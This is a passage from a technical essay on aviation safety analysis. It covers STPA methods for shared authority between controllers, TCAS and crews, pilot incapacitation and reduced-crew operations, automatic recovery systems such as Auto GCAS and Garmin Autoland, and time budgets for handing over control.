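which leaves an interval with no command in force. With c₁ always acting first, there are eight such orderings. If the agents differ, as a controller and a cockpit device do, the analyst needs the eight mirror images too.

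Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, describes an analysis meant to find gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In the first list, a gap is a combination in which neither agent gives a command that the situation demands, and an overlap is one in which both agents act. Transfers appear in the timing list.

The number of combinations to list grows quickly. If n agents can each give any of k commands, there are 2ⁿᵏ combinations before timing is considered, which is 512 for three agents with three commands and about a million for four agents with five. To manage this growth, Kopeikin's algorithm first treats the agents and commands more abstractly, and it automates part of the listing.

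To explain how a team could produce an unsafe combination, the analyst examines each agent's reasoning and then nine features of teamwork, which Kopeikin and colleagues call collaborative dynamics. Three concern coordination. Agents pass messages to their peers, keep their understanding of the situation aligned, and help each other close control loops, as when one gives a command and another reports the result. Three concern authority, which agents may share, hand over or redistribute as they work. The remaining three are changes in who outranks whom, who belongs to the team, and which members can communicate.

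They then looked for these features in 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, from formation flying to drone swarms. Systems not yet in service had more of them than systems in use. They warn that the sample does not represent aviation as a whole, and proposals are often more ambitious than what gets built. Still, the difference suggests that designers are moving towards the arrangements that ordinary STPA handles least well.

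Kopeikin applied the extended method, STPA-Teaming, in a full case study of crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but the test is weak, because a second analysis of any system tends to find something new, and Kopeikin had invented the method. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, by Bishop, gives some evidence that others can use it. Bishop analyzed a system in which two aircraft must point lasers at each other to hold a link, and traced losses of communication to poor coordination between the aircraft as well as to failed components.

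### A controller's "descend" and a TCAS "climb"

The Überlingen collision is a small worked example. The controller can tell aircraft A to descend while TCAS tells it to climb and tells aircraft B, converging at the same height, to descend. Each source has only one command here, so there are four combinations instead of sixteen. The table adds the four orderings that matter most.

| "Descend" from the controller | "Climb" from TCAS | Hazardous when |
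|---|---|---|
| Not given | Not given | A and B are on a collision course |
| Given | Not given | B is also descending, or too little time is left for A to get clear |
| Not given | Given | A cannot climb, or the controller, unaware of the advisory, sends another aircraft into the space above |
| Given | Given | A's crew obeys the controller while B's crew obeys its own TCAS |
| Starts first | Starts second | A is already descending and has to reverse within seconds |
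| Starts second | Starts first | A's crew takes the order as newer information and abandons the climb |
| Still in force | Starts | Nobody withdraws the order, so the crew has two live instructions |
| Still in force | Ends | A's crew resumes the descent while B is still below |

At Überlingen, the controller gave the instruction seven seconds before the advisory and repeated it seven seconds after, so the crew faced both sequences, instruction first and advisory first, within 15 seconds.

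A search for conflicting commands, such as the priority check in model checking, would flag the cases in which both instructions are in force. It would miss the case in which neither source issues an instruction and the case in which the only instruction is an order to descend that comes too late. The STPA table includes both missed cases because the analyst judges each combination against the hazard, loss of separation, rather than against a rule about commands.

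The next job is to find causes. For the case in which A's crew receives both instructions, they include the following:

- The controller has no feedback that TCAS has issued an advisory.
- TCAS takes no account of what the controller has said.
- The crew's manuals disagree about which instruction comes first.
- The controller notices the conflict so late that the order and the advisory almost coincide.

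Different causes need different repairs. A link that displayed advisories to the controller would have prevented the repeated order at Überlingen, if he had been looking at the right screen. It could not have prevented the original order, because there was no advisory to display yet. The rule that the German investigators proposed, which gives the advisory priority, covers both orders but places the whole burden on a crew that may already be descending. An earlier alert would mean the controller did not have to intervene in the last half-minute. An analyst who identified only "conflicting commands" as the cause might choose any one of these repairs and consider the problem solved.

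### Deciding who does what from the hazards

So far, the analyst has examined an arrangement that someone else proposed. Poh argued that designers usually evaluate the safety of air traffic concepts only after creating them, and wanted hazard analysis to shape the arrangement from the start.

Poh's framework defines the control jobs before deciding who will do them. It derives requirements from the scenarios in an initial STPA, then derives the jobs, which Poh calls "responsibilities", from those requirements. Collision avoidance has five: steering aircraft out of conflicts, making sure there is enough capacity, making sure each aircraft always has an alternative path, controlling access to the airspace, and keeping information about the aircraft current. For each job, Poh works out what the agent doing it must know, what feedback will keep that knowledge current, and what commands the agent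 must be able to give. For example, whoever steers aircraft out of conflicts needs their positions, their planned routes, confirmation that they have received any change of route, and notice of any aircraft that is not communicating.

The designer assigns the jobs only after that. Each agent that receives a job also receives the commands and feedback that go with it. This guards against a common fault in allocation tables, in which the agent responsible for a job lacks the information to do it.

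The number of possible assignments is

N = mⁿ

for n jobs and m agents, if each job goes to a single agent. Four jobs and three agents give 3⁴ = 81. If agents may share jobs, each job can go to any of seven groups of agents and the total rises to 7⁴ = 2,401. Nobody can examine every option for a real airspace, so Poh uses the scenarios to choose which to look at. If a scenario arises because two agents hold different versions of the same information, that is a reason to give both jobs to one agent.

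Poh recounts that Leveson had earlier applied this reasoning to a robot for servicing the space shuttle's heat tiles. The robot had stabiliser legs to stop it from tipping over while its arm was extended. In the original design, separate controllers moved the arm and the legs, and the STPA identified many scenarios in which the legs folded too soon or the arm extended too early. Giving both to one controller made the movements much easier to coordinate. Merging TCAS with the air traffic controller would not be suitable, however, because TCAS is a backup for when the controller misses something, and the merger would remove that backup as well as the conflict.

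To compare options, Poh analyses each with STPA, combines the resulting scenarios into one list and marks which options each scenario can occur in. If the analyst marks that a scenario cannot occur in an option, they must record the assumption behind that judgment, such as that crews will receive an instruction in time, so that it can be checked later. Where the options differ, the analyst records how, for instance in how quickly each can resolve a conflict among several aircraft in crowded airspace. A scenario that occurs in every option is left out of the comparison, but it remains a hazard, and reassigning the work among those options will not remove it.

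In the air taxi study, Poh compared a centralised way of avoiding collisions with a decentralised one and found the advantages and drawbacks that earlier research had reported, along with others. Poh then designed a third, preferred option and repeated the analysis in more detail, treating collision avoidance as a shared job. The second analysis opens with the Überlingen mid-air collision, lists unsafe combinations, and divides conflict prevention into six smaller tasks before comparing two more options.

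The method is a clear improvement on choosing a level of automation and testing it afterwards. The evidence that it leads to safer designs is weaker, because the thesis compares its findings with other people's analyses, not with systems that have flown. The comparison table also doesn't weight the scenarios, so a designer who sees that one option avoids nine scenarios and another avoids six different ones still has to judge which set matters more.

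### Comparisons with the older methods

Researchers have compared STPA with failure analysis by counting what each finds in the same system, but the totals are hard to interpret. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) cites one such comparison, which applied STPA, FMEA and two other methods to automatic emergency brakes. An FMEA entry is one way for one part to fail, while an STPA scenario may describe a chain of events that involves several people and a piece of software. An analyst can also raise the STPA total by splitting scenarios more finely.

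Poh also objects to comparing designs by how many unsafe control actions STPA finds in each, as one earlier study partly did for four automated parking designs. A count can favor the wrong design, since one with 20 trivial hazards is better than one with two fatal ones. Poh argues that designers need criteria that fit the particular system.

Mars Polar Lander and Überlingen are good illustrations, but everyone who analyses them now knows how they ended. A more useful test would be whether STPA, applied before an accident, finds a cause that failure analysis misses.

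The methods also serve different purposes, and some engineers use them together. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites work that combines STPA with FMEA for road vehicles and with fault trees for teams of people and mobile robots. Using STPA with fault trees seems sensible for a design with shared authority, because STPA can identify a combination of commands that must never occur, and a fault tree can then show which equipment failures would allow it.

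### Objections and replies

STPA depends heavily on the analyst. *FASR*, which introduces a software tool of the same name, notes that analysts do most of the steps by hand, which takes time and invites mistakes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) says that proper training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, with extensive practice on real systems.

The method's developers have responded mainly by adding structure. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a more formal way to construct the causal scenarios, which Thomas says has been tested for eight years. The FASR tool finds unsafe control actions automatically from an engineering model of the system. The list of sixteen combinations gives analysts the same starting cases, though they can still disagree about which contexts make a case dangerous. More seriously, if analysts leave an agent out of the control diagram,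 as they could easily have done with the maintenance technicians at Zurich, every later step of the analysis omits that agent too.

One practical complaint is the volume of output. In Poh's thesis, the unsafe control actions for a single abstract command are numbered up to at least 39, and the requirements run to at least 88. The results appendices fill more than 80 pages, most of which concern only collision avoidance. A reviewer with this much to read may well skim an important entry.

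Analysts can keep the list short by starting at a high level and adding detail only where a hazard requires it. They can also rank the entries, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* develops a way to do this for electric air taxis. Ranking makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is a risky way to decide what to leave out, because an overlap between two agents will look improbable to anyone who assumes that they follow their procedures.

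One objection to STPA is that it gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a hazard is rare enough to accept. Its defenders reply that early probability figures are often guesses, and that demanding them distorts the analysis. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis on the risk matrix used by the US Department of Defense, argues that analysts overlook hazards they cannot quantify and discover them only after something has gone wrong. In 2002 there was no meaningful failure rate for the combination of events that occurred at Überlingen, but it would have been a mistake to leave that combination out of an analysis for that reason.

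The reply is a convincing defence of looking for hazards without numbers, but a weaker argument for never producing numbers. TCAS advisories and controllers' instructions will sometimes coincide in any airspace that has both, and a designer choosing between an earlier alert and a new data link needs to know how often each would help. Simulating many encounters can supply these estimates once someone has identified the combination to simulate.

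## Testing the design with a weakened or missing agent

Many STPA scenarios begin with an agent that is too busy, ill or badly informed to do its part. An allocation table can hide this problem because analysts fill it in assuming that every agent is fully functional. Each "can" in the earlier table of descent tasks reflects that assumption, and analysts can test the design by crossing out these entries.

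### Crossing out capabilities

The analyst lists the ways in which each agent can weaken and removes the affected capabilities from the table. What to remove depends on the weakness:

- A failed sensor removes every task that depends on its readings, whichever agent does the task.
- A lost link removes tasks that need information from the other end, even if both agents are healthy.
- Overload removes the tasks that an agent drops first, which are often monitoring tasks.
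- Incapacitation removes all of a person's tasks, or some of them if it is partial.
- Operation outside design limits removes the automation's tasks, usually when the flight is already difficult.

The analyst then repeats the test for comprehensiveness for each set of weaknesses, D:

for every D, every foreseen situation s and every task t that s requires, there is an agent a such that able(a, t, s, D) and entitled(a, t, s, D)

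When an agent can no longer perform a task, the analyst looks for another agent to take it over. Any agent responsible for a task needs information and spare capacity, but one taking over also needs time to do so. In *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6*, a NASA list of research problems in autonomy, Ballin (2016) adds that designers should assess whether people can take part in a recovery at all, and provide an alternative if they can't.

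In the descent example, clearances go by data link straight into the autoflight system. Suppose the aircraft also has an ordinary voice radio. Four single weaknesses then have these effects:

| Weakness | Task that loses its owner | Heir | What the analyst should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data link fails | Set the cleared height | Pilot | Whether the pilot has time to take the clearance by voice and dial it in |
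| The autoflight system disconnects | Set the cleared height, follow the path | Pilot | Whether the pilot can also judge when to use the speed brakes, since the system no longer requests drag |
| The pilot passes out | Extend the speed brakes | Nobody | How fast or high the aircraft will be without them |
| The controller is overloaded | Clear the aircraft to a lower height | Nobody in the table | Whether a second controller is close enough to help |

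The last row describes Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision, when the second controller had gone to rest.

### Why pairs matter

The cleared height can still be set when any one of the weaknesses in the table occurs alone. If the data link fails, the pilot hears the clearance by radio, and if the pilot passes out, the clearance still arrives by data link. If both happen on the same flight, the controller cannot reach the autoflight system or the pilot, and the aircraft will not descend below the last height it received.

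A task that two agents can each perform still gets done if one of them is removed. Removing agents one at a time therefore reveals only the tasks that have no backup, and testing the backup requires removing two agents at once.

In some pairs, the agent who takes over the work has the skill but not the capacity. Suppose the autoflight system disconnects just as the controller changes the route. The pilot is still marked "can" for every action. But if the pilot can handle three actions at once and is already doing two, taking on two more makes four, so one has to wait.

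A list of n weaknesses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 weaknesses give 190 pairs, as well as 1,140 groups of three. Analysts can't study all of these closely, so they should start with pairs that a single event can cause.

Loss of cabin pressure is an example, because it can disable everyone in the cockpit at once. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, point out that the known airline accidents involving incapacitation mostly fit this pattern. In 2005, lack of oxygen disabled both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737, which flew on under autopilot and crashed near Athens. (The other accidents they mention are pilot suicides, such as the Germanwings crash of 2015.)

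### Agents that do not know they are impaired

Doctors and regulators classify pilot incapacitation as total or partial, and as obvious or subtle. A pilot with food poisoning can say so and hand over the controls, but one who is short of oxygen may feel fine. In a partial, subtle case, a pilot might answer the radio and move the right switches but no longer judge the situation properly.

Automation has the same problem. An autopilot that detects contradictory airspeed readings can sound an alarm and disconnect. But if several probes fail in the same way and agree on a wrong speed, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a research project on detecting such failures. False satellite navigation signals can cause a similar error by giving a wrong but plausible position.

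When no one notices that an agent has weakened, nothing starts the transfer of its tasks to another agent. The weakened agent keeps its tasks and authority, and others continue to trust its commands. The analyst should therefore run each test twice, once with the agent announcing its weakness and once without. The second run needs an extra row in the table, "notice that this agent can no longer do its tasks", with an owner that has independent information.

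In an airliner today, each pilot is responsible for noticing when the other is incapacitated and taking over. Crews learn to suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken communications. In a 1971 simulator study of subtle incapacitation, which Rutten and colleagues cite, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Even after noticing, a pilot can find it hard to take over from someone who insists that nothing is wrong.

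Incapacitation is easier to handle when it is obvious. In October 2022, a KLM Cityhopper first officer became incapacitated with little warning just after take-off from Dublin. The captain took over and had a cabin crew member help secure the first officer, according to AeroInside's *KLM Cityhopper E175 at Dublin on Oct 19th 2022, first officer incapacitated* (2024).

A ground controller is a poor substitute for a second pilot. According to SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation*, the first sign that the whole crew is incapacitated may be that nobody answers the radio. The controller can then do little except keep other aircraft out of the way.

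### Flying an airliner with one pilot awake

Manufacturers have proposed removing one pilot from the cockpit for part of a flight, which provides a real case for testing this method. European rules require two pilots on jet airliners. Long flights carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would take turns flying alone in cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have one pilot on board from take-off to landing.

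EASA commissioned a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, to study whether either idea could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the group's literature reviews, interviews with industry, survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The researchers first described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, such as an engine failure or a sick passenger. They then worked through each situation again with one pilot resting for up to 150 minutes.

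Today's rules already allow something similar called "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. This is a good argument that a lone pilot in cruise is not a wholly new risk, but the nap is much shorter and the sleeping pilot is usually still in the cockpit.

### Incapacitation and fatigue

Sudden medical incapacitation is rare. Rutten and colleagues give its rate as 0.45 cases per million flight hours in one passage and 0.45 per ten million in others. The first figure matches the US study they cite.

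Aviation doctors use a "1% rule" to decide how much risk they can accept from one pilot. A 1% chance of incapacitation in a year works out at

0.01 / 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The rule assumes that the second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. While that pilot sleeps, the automation would have to provide the same reduction, so it could fail in no more than roughly one incapacitation in a thousand. European rules also bar some pilots, including everyone aged 60 or over, from flying commercially without another pilot, so Rutten and colleagues want a new way of assessing medical risk before anyone introduces reduced crews.

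In their survey, the 6,300 pilots whose answers they used reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague once in 10,000 flight hours on average, more than 200 times the rate in the medical records. The pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation once in about 435 hours.

These numbers are probably too high for medical events. Pilots answered from memory, and the survey did not define subtle incapacitation. It reached pilots partly through unions that oppose reduced crews, and a few very large answers raised the averages. But much of the difference may be real, because many pilots counted falling asleep. Fatigue was the most common problem, cited in 39% of the answers that named one. Until an alarm wakes them, a sleeping pilot can't respond any better than a sick one, so a designer who used only the medical rate would leave out a large part of the risk.

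One of the experiments supports the same conclusion. Crews flew an Airbus A320 simulator while one pilot rested, and 80% of them reported high fatigue during the solo period. Several of the pilots flying alone thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The solo work was not hard, and they were bored. The sample was small, but we would expect a person with little to do for two hours to get sleepy.

The researchers looked for a machine that could notice a failing pilot as well as a colleague does, and found none:

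- Heart and brain sensors pick up false signals from movement or electrical equipment, and many pilots would refuse to wear them. Data protection law also restricts their use.
- Cameras can measure how far the eyelids have closed, but sunglasses and changing light affect them.
- Boeing has a monitor that displays an alert when nobody has touched certain controls for a set time. In cruise, however, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods.
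- Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes or so. They might arrive too late or miss subtle signs, and cargo aircraft usually have no cabin crew.

A button that the pilot must press at intervals, as on some trains, would detect some cases of incapacitation. But train drivers sometimes operate such devices out of habit without being fully alert, and a collapsed driver's weight can hold down a pedal. The US pilots' union ALPA says in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) that no available algorithm can reliably detect incapacitation in flight.

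### Losing the cross-check

The second pilot also catches mistakes. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In each of two flights, one pilot left the cockpit and the other had to deal with a problem alone. On one flight, a passenger's illness got worse, and on the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession.

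All nine lone pilots carried out the hydraulic failure checklist correctly. Three rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10, and one rated it close to zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several pilots said that the A350's autopilot, which kept working throughout, made the flight manageable, and that an older aircraft would have been much harder.

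On the other flight, one lone pilot chose to divert to a closed airport. He realised his mistake when he explained the plan to his returning colleague. So part of the value of a second pilot may come from having to explain a decision, and the researchers suggest that a lone pilot could try explaining it aloud to a rubber duck. That might catch some errors, but a pilot who does not know that an airport is closed may well explain the plan without noticing the mistake.

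The experiment shows what kinds of error can occur but not how often they would occur. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and did not sleep, and the crews knew something would interrupt the rest. The experiment also had no comparable group of two-pilot crews to show how many of these errors a colleague would have prevented.

In some of the study's most serious cases, a single event disables two agents. After a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the pilot flying has to put on an oxygen mask, and the sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and do the same. The allocation lists the second pilot as the first's replacement, but the event that disables the first may disable the second too.

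A more ordinary case, a toilet break, involves no failure. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and the solo period could last two and a half hours. If the pilot flying can't wait, one pilot is out of the cockpit while the other has just woken and may not think clearly for up to 35 minutes.

### The verdict and the positions

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that extended minimum-crew flight is as safe as flight with two pilots. Their main concerns were incapacitation, cross-checking and how slowly a pilot recovers after waking. This conclusion is about a lack of evidence and leaves open whether a better cockpit could meet that standard. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they had in mind, so the study could not assess how well those systems would work.

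The same group was more sceptical about single-pilot flight. In *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025), Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that an aircraft that can survive losing its only pilot must be able to fly and land itself. The pilot would then be there mainly to make decisions that nobody foresaw, after hours of monitoring. A pilot on the ground could help but would depend on a radio link, so the loss of both that link and the onboard pilot is another combination to test.

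They also cite US accident data for 1980–1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On-demand flights, such as charters, had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all with a single pilot. These figures overstate the difference, because a lone pilot who recovers and lands safely may never appear in accident data. The small aircraft of that period also had nothing like today's automation.

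*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Mexico Business News, January 2025) reported that EASA had moved its target date for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. After the study ended in June, EASA said its rulemaking would concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It may reconsider smaller crews if a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload proves useful on those flights. This order is sensible because airlines can learn how often the monitor misses a drowsy pilot while a second pilot is there to notice.

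Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise with some additional support. Airbus's aims in 2022 included managing incapacitation, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. Some of its aircraft can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure and follow a TCAS resolution advisory without the pilot. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), AFM expected Airbus to continue its research. The European Union is still funding work on automation that could take over from an incapacitated single pilot, according to CORDIS.

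Pilot unions reject both concepts. The European Cockpit Association's position paper describes extended minimum-crew flight as a way to stretch limits on flying hours and as a step towards single-pilot flight. The international pilots' federation IFALPA welcomed the study as confirmation of its concerns but acknowledged that it was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and manufacturers in selling aircraft, but the researchers' findings on detection and cross-checking support the unions.

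The claim about flying hours is less settled. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators planned to relax the limits, and expected little economic benefit unless they did. Pilots in the A350 experiment still worried that airlines would plan flights around the solo periods. Waking a colleague early could then mean abandoning the destination, which would pressure the lone pilot to wait.

### Automatic recovery in fighters

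Some aircraft already have automation that takes over when a pilot cannot fly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16 and F-35 fighters, does this without assessing the pilot's condition. Using a stored terrain map, it repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes the controls and flies the manoeuvre.

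The system does not act until almost the last moment when recovery is still possible. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and earlier intervention would interfere with them so often that they would switch the system off. By the time it acts, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. The pilot can override it, and gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

The US Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten F-16 pilots since 2014. In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive as he was regaining consciousness. Counting saves always means judging what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

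An airliner cannot pull up so sharply, so its system would have to act much earlier and have more chances to be wrong. The US Air Force has tested a version for less agile aircraft. Rutten and colleagues see a use for it on reduced-crew flights over the Himalayas, where an engine failure could force an aircraft down towards the mountains while the only pilot awake was incapacitated. They would otherwise keep reduced crews off such routes. Auto GCAS also cannot land the aircraft, so it helps only if a pilot recovers in time to do so.

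### Emergency autoland and its first real use

Garmin's Autoland finishes the flight without the pilot. It starts when someone presses a button or when the pilot has stopped interacting with the aircraft. It then announces the emergency by radio, lands at an airport it has chosen and stops on the runway. A pilot who is able to fly can disengage it and take back control.

The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the aircraft was at 23,000 feet and that Autoland activated automatically. The system landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and nobody was hurt. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Garmin confirmed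 the activation. The Federal Aviation Administration also said that the system had activated after the pilot lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

Early reports that the system had rescued an incapacitated pilot, such as Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, appear to be wrong. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots remained conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). They could have disengaged Autoland but chose to monitor it because conditions were difficult. The mistake may have come from the aircraft's automated radio calls, which announced "pilot incapacitation", according to a summary by Particle.news.

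By the operator's account, the event was a successful test of the automatic flight and landing but not of the system's ability to recognise an incapacitated pilot. The system treated two pilots who could still fly as incapacitated. This did little harm because they could monitor and overrule it. In an airliner, the same false alarm could divert hundreds of passengers, but making the system slower to act to prevent this would delay help for a pilot who really had collapsed.

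## Testing the handover of control

A slower trigger would prevent false alarms like the one over Colorado, but it would also leave less time for the agent taking over. Because the aircraft keeps moving during a handover, the analyst tests whether the handover can be completed before the new agent must be in control.

### The time budget

When a pilot takes over from automation, the transition has six stages:

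1. Trigger: a sensor or program detects that control should change, and sounds an alert or disconnects the automation.
2. Notice: the pilot hears, sees or feels the change.
3. Understanding: the pilot works out what has gone wrong and who is flying.
4. Decision: the pilot chooses what to do.
5. Action: the pilot moves the controls.
6. Aircraft response: the aircraft's path changes enough to avoid the danger.

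If stage i takes time tᵢ, and T is the time available, the test is

P(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆ > T) ≤ p

where p is the highest chance of running out of time that the designer will accept. Each tᵢ is a distribution, because pilots and situations differ. Adding up six averages gives the length of a typical handover, but the slow ones cause the accidents. The stages also tend to be slow together, since a confusing failure delays notice, understanding and decision at once. An analyst who treats them as independent will therefore underestimate how often a handover takes far too long.

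When automation takes over from a pilot, the middle stages take almost no time. The trigger takes up most of the time allowed, because the system first has to establish that the pilot is not about to act.

### Thirty-five seconds to gain height

TCAS makes a good worked example because its designers fixed the time available. At high altitude, a resolution advisory comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach. Suppose a crew in level flight hears "climb", responds after r seconds, pulls up at a quarter of g and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. That rate is v = 25 feet per second, and a quarter of g is a ≈ 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft takes v/a ≈ 3.1 seconds to reach it. The height gained by the closest approach is

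h = v × (35 − r − v/2a)

- With a 5-second response, h = 25 × (35 − 5 − 1.55) ≈ 710 feet.
- With a 15-second response, h = 25 × (35 − 15 − 1.55) ≈ 460 feet.

Each second of delay reduces the height gained by 25 feet. The designer can also work backwards from the height needed. If this aircraft has to gain 500 feet, the crew has about 13 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act.

The aircraft's motion at the time of the alert also matters. If a crew is descending at 1,500 feet per minute and takes five seconds to respond, it loses 125 feet before responding and then needs 6.2 seconds to reverse its vertical speed. It ends up about 470 feet above its starting height, barely higher than a crew that was flying level and waited 15 seconds. A controller's order to descend just before a "climb" advisory can therefore use up much of the budget.

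Averages can hide a failure. If nine crews in ten respond after five seconds and the tenth never responds, the average gain of 640 feet looks adequate even though the tenth crew gains nothing.

### How crews respond to advisories

Designers normally assume the five-second delay and the quarter-g pull for a first advisory. If TCAS then changes its advisory, they allow the crew only 2.5 seconds to respond, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*. They also assume a harder pull of 0.35 g if the new advisory reverses the old one or requires a faster climb or descent.

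*The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) compared these assumptions with a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and contain 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski's shorter account of the study, reports that crews followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share that flew the opposite way at 34%.

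These figures appear to come from a check eight seconds after the advisory, which is a harsh test because even a crew in level flight that responds exactly as the designers assume doesn't reach 1,500 feet per minute until 8.1 seconds. A crew told to descend while climbing at that rate would still be climbing very slightly at eight seconds, so some of the 34% may have been complying. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and the limit on acceleration. They also checked again at 12 seconds, when the results were markedly better, but crews were still not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly.

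Because the radar picture updates only every four seconds, the study can't give individual reaction times, only points on the distribution, such as the share of crews who had reached the required rate by 8 or 12 seconds. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews. Aircraft passed further apart vertically when crews followed the advisory. The study did not examine why crews failed to comply.

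Some of those crews probably chose not to comply. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) cites a US estimate that pilots comply with 41% of "climb" advisories and 59% of "descend" advisories. US pilots may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear. The paper also cites a US count in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already separated by a normal 500 feet of height. A low compliance figure can therefore include both pilots who were slow and pilots who understood the situation and declined to act. Anyone setting the time budget needs to count these groups separately, because more time would help only the slow pilots. Londner and Moss also found that response varies with the encounter, so simulations that apply one average to every encounter can understate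 the risk of collision.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports an experiment in which pilots complied with collision-avoidance advisories for 96.6% of their duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Letting the aircraft respond automatically increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the time in compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory or uses the flight display to guide a pilot flying by hand. An automatic response removes most of the human stages, though the crew still has to understand what the aircraft is doing.

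Response times to other alerts vary even more. In an experiment reported in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020), volunteers who were waiting for a sound pressed a joystick button about one second after hearing it. In the earlier French simulator study, half the pilots took 18 seconds or more to deal with an autopilot that had disconnected while another alarm was sounding. Both groups only had to press a button. The difference was largely in how long they took to understand what had happened, so measuring reflexes tests only a small part of the handover.

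### Brief gaps and lasting disagreements

Some transition problems end by themselves. For example, an autopilot disconnects and nobody flies for two seconds before the pilot takes the controls, or the pilot and the automation both steer for a moment before one of them stops. The analyst can measure how long the gap or overlap lasts and how far the aircraft strays during it, and include both in the time budget.

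A handover can meet its time budget and still leave a false belief about who is in charge or what the other agent has done, and that belief can last until something goes wrong. The Ressac helicopter's safety pilot took over without difficulty, but by the time the pilot handed control back, the software had crossed off a waypoint that the team still expected the helicopter to visit.

Ladkin describes a three-way disagreement in the Überlingen collision. He asks what each party could have known or correctly inferred from the information it had received, leaving aside lapses of memory or attention:

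| Party | Had information that TCAS had issued advisories | Had information pointing to a third aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | No | No |
| Boeing crew | Yes | No |
| Tupolev crew | Yes | Yes |

The controller's slip of the tongue, "two o'clock", completed this set of contradictory views. Ladkin places the disagreement in the first few seconds of the encounter, but the slip came 16 seconds after the advisory, so the full disagreement can have lasted only for the final 20 seconds. The controller was unaware of the advisories from the start, however, and Ladkin suggests announcing them to controllers automatically.

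To find lasting problems, the analyst has to apply the agreement condition from model checking again after the handover is complete. The check should cover which agent is now flying and the targets, modes and plans that changed while the other agent was in control.

### Offer, acceptance, confirmation and fallback

Two pilots swap control with a short spoken exchange. One says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first repeats "you have control". Handovers that involve automation need the same steps, plus a plan for when nobody answers:

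- Offer: the agent in control says which task it is handing over and what state the aircraft is in, and keeps flying.
- Acceptance: the other agent signals that it is ready and takes the task.
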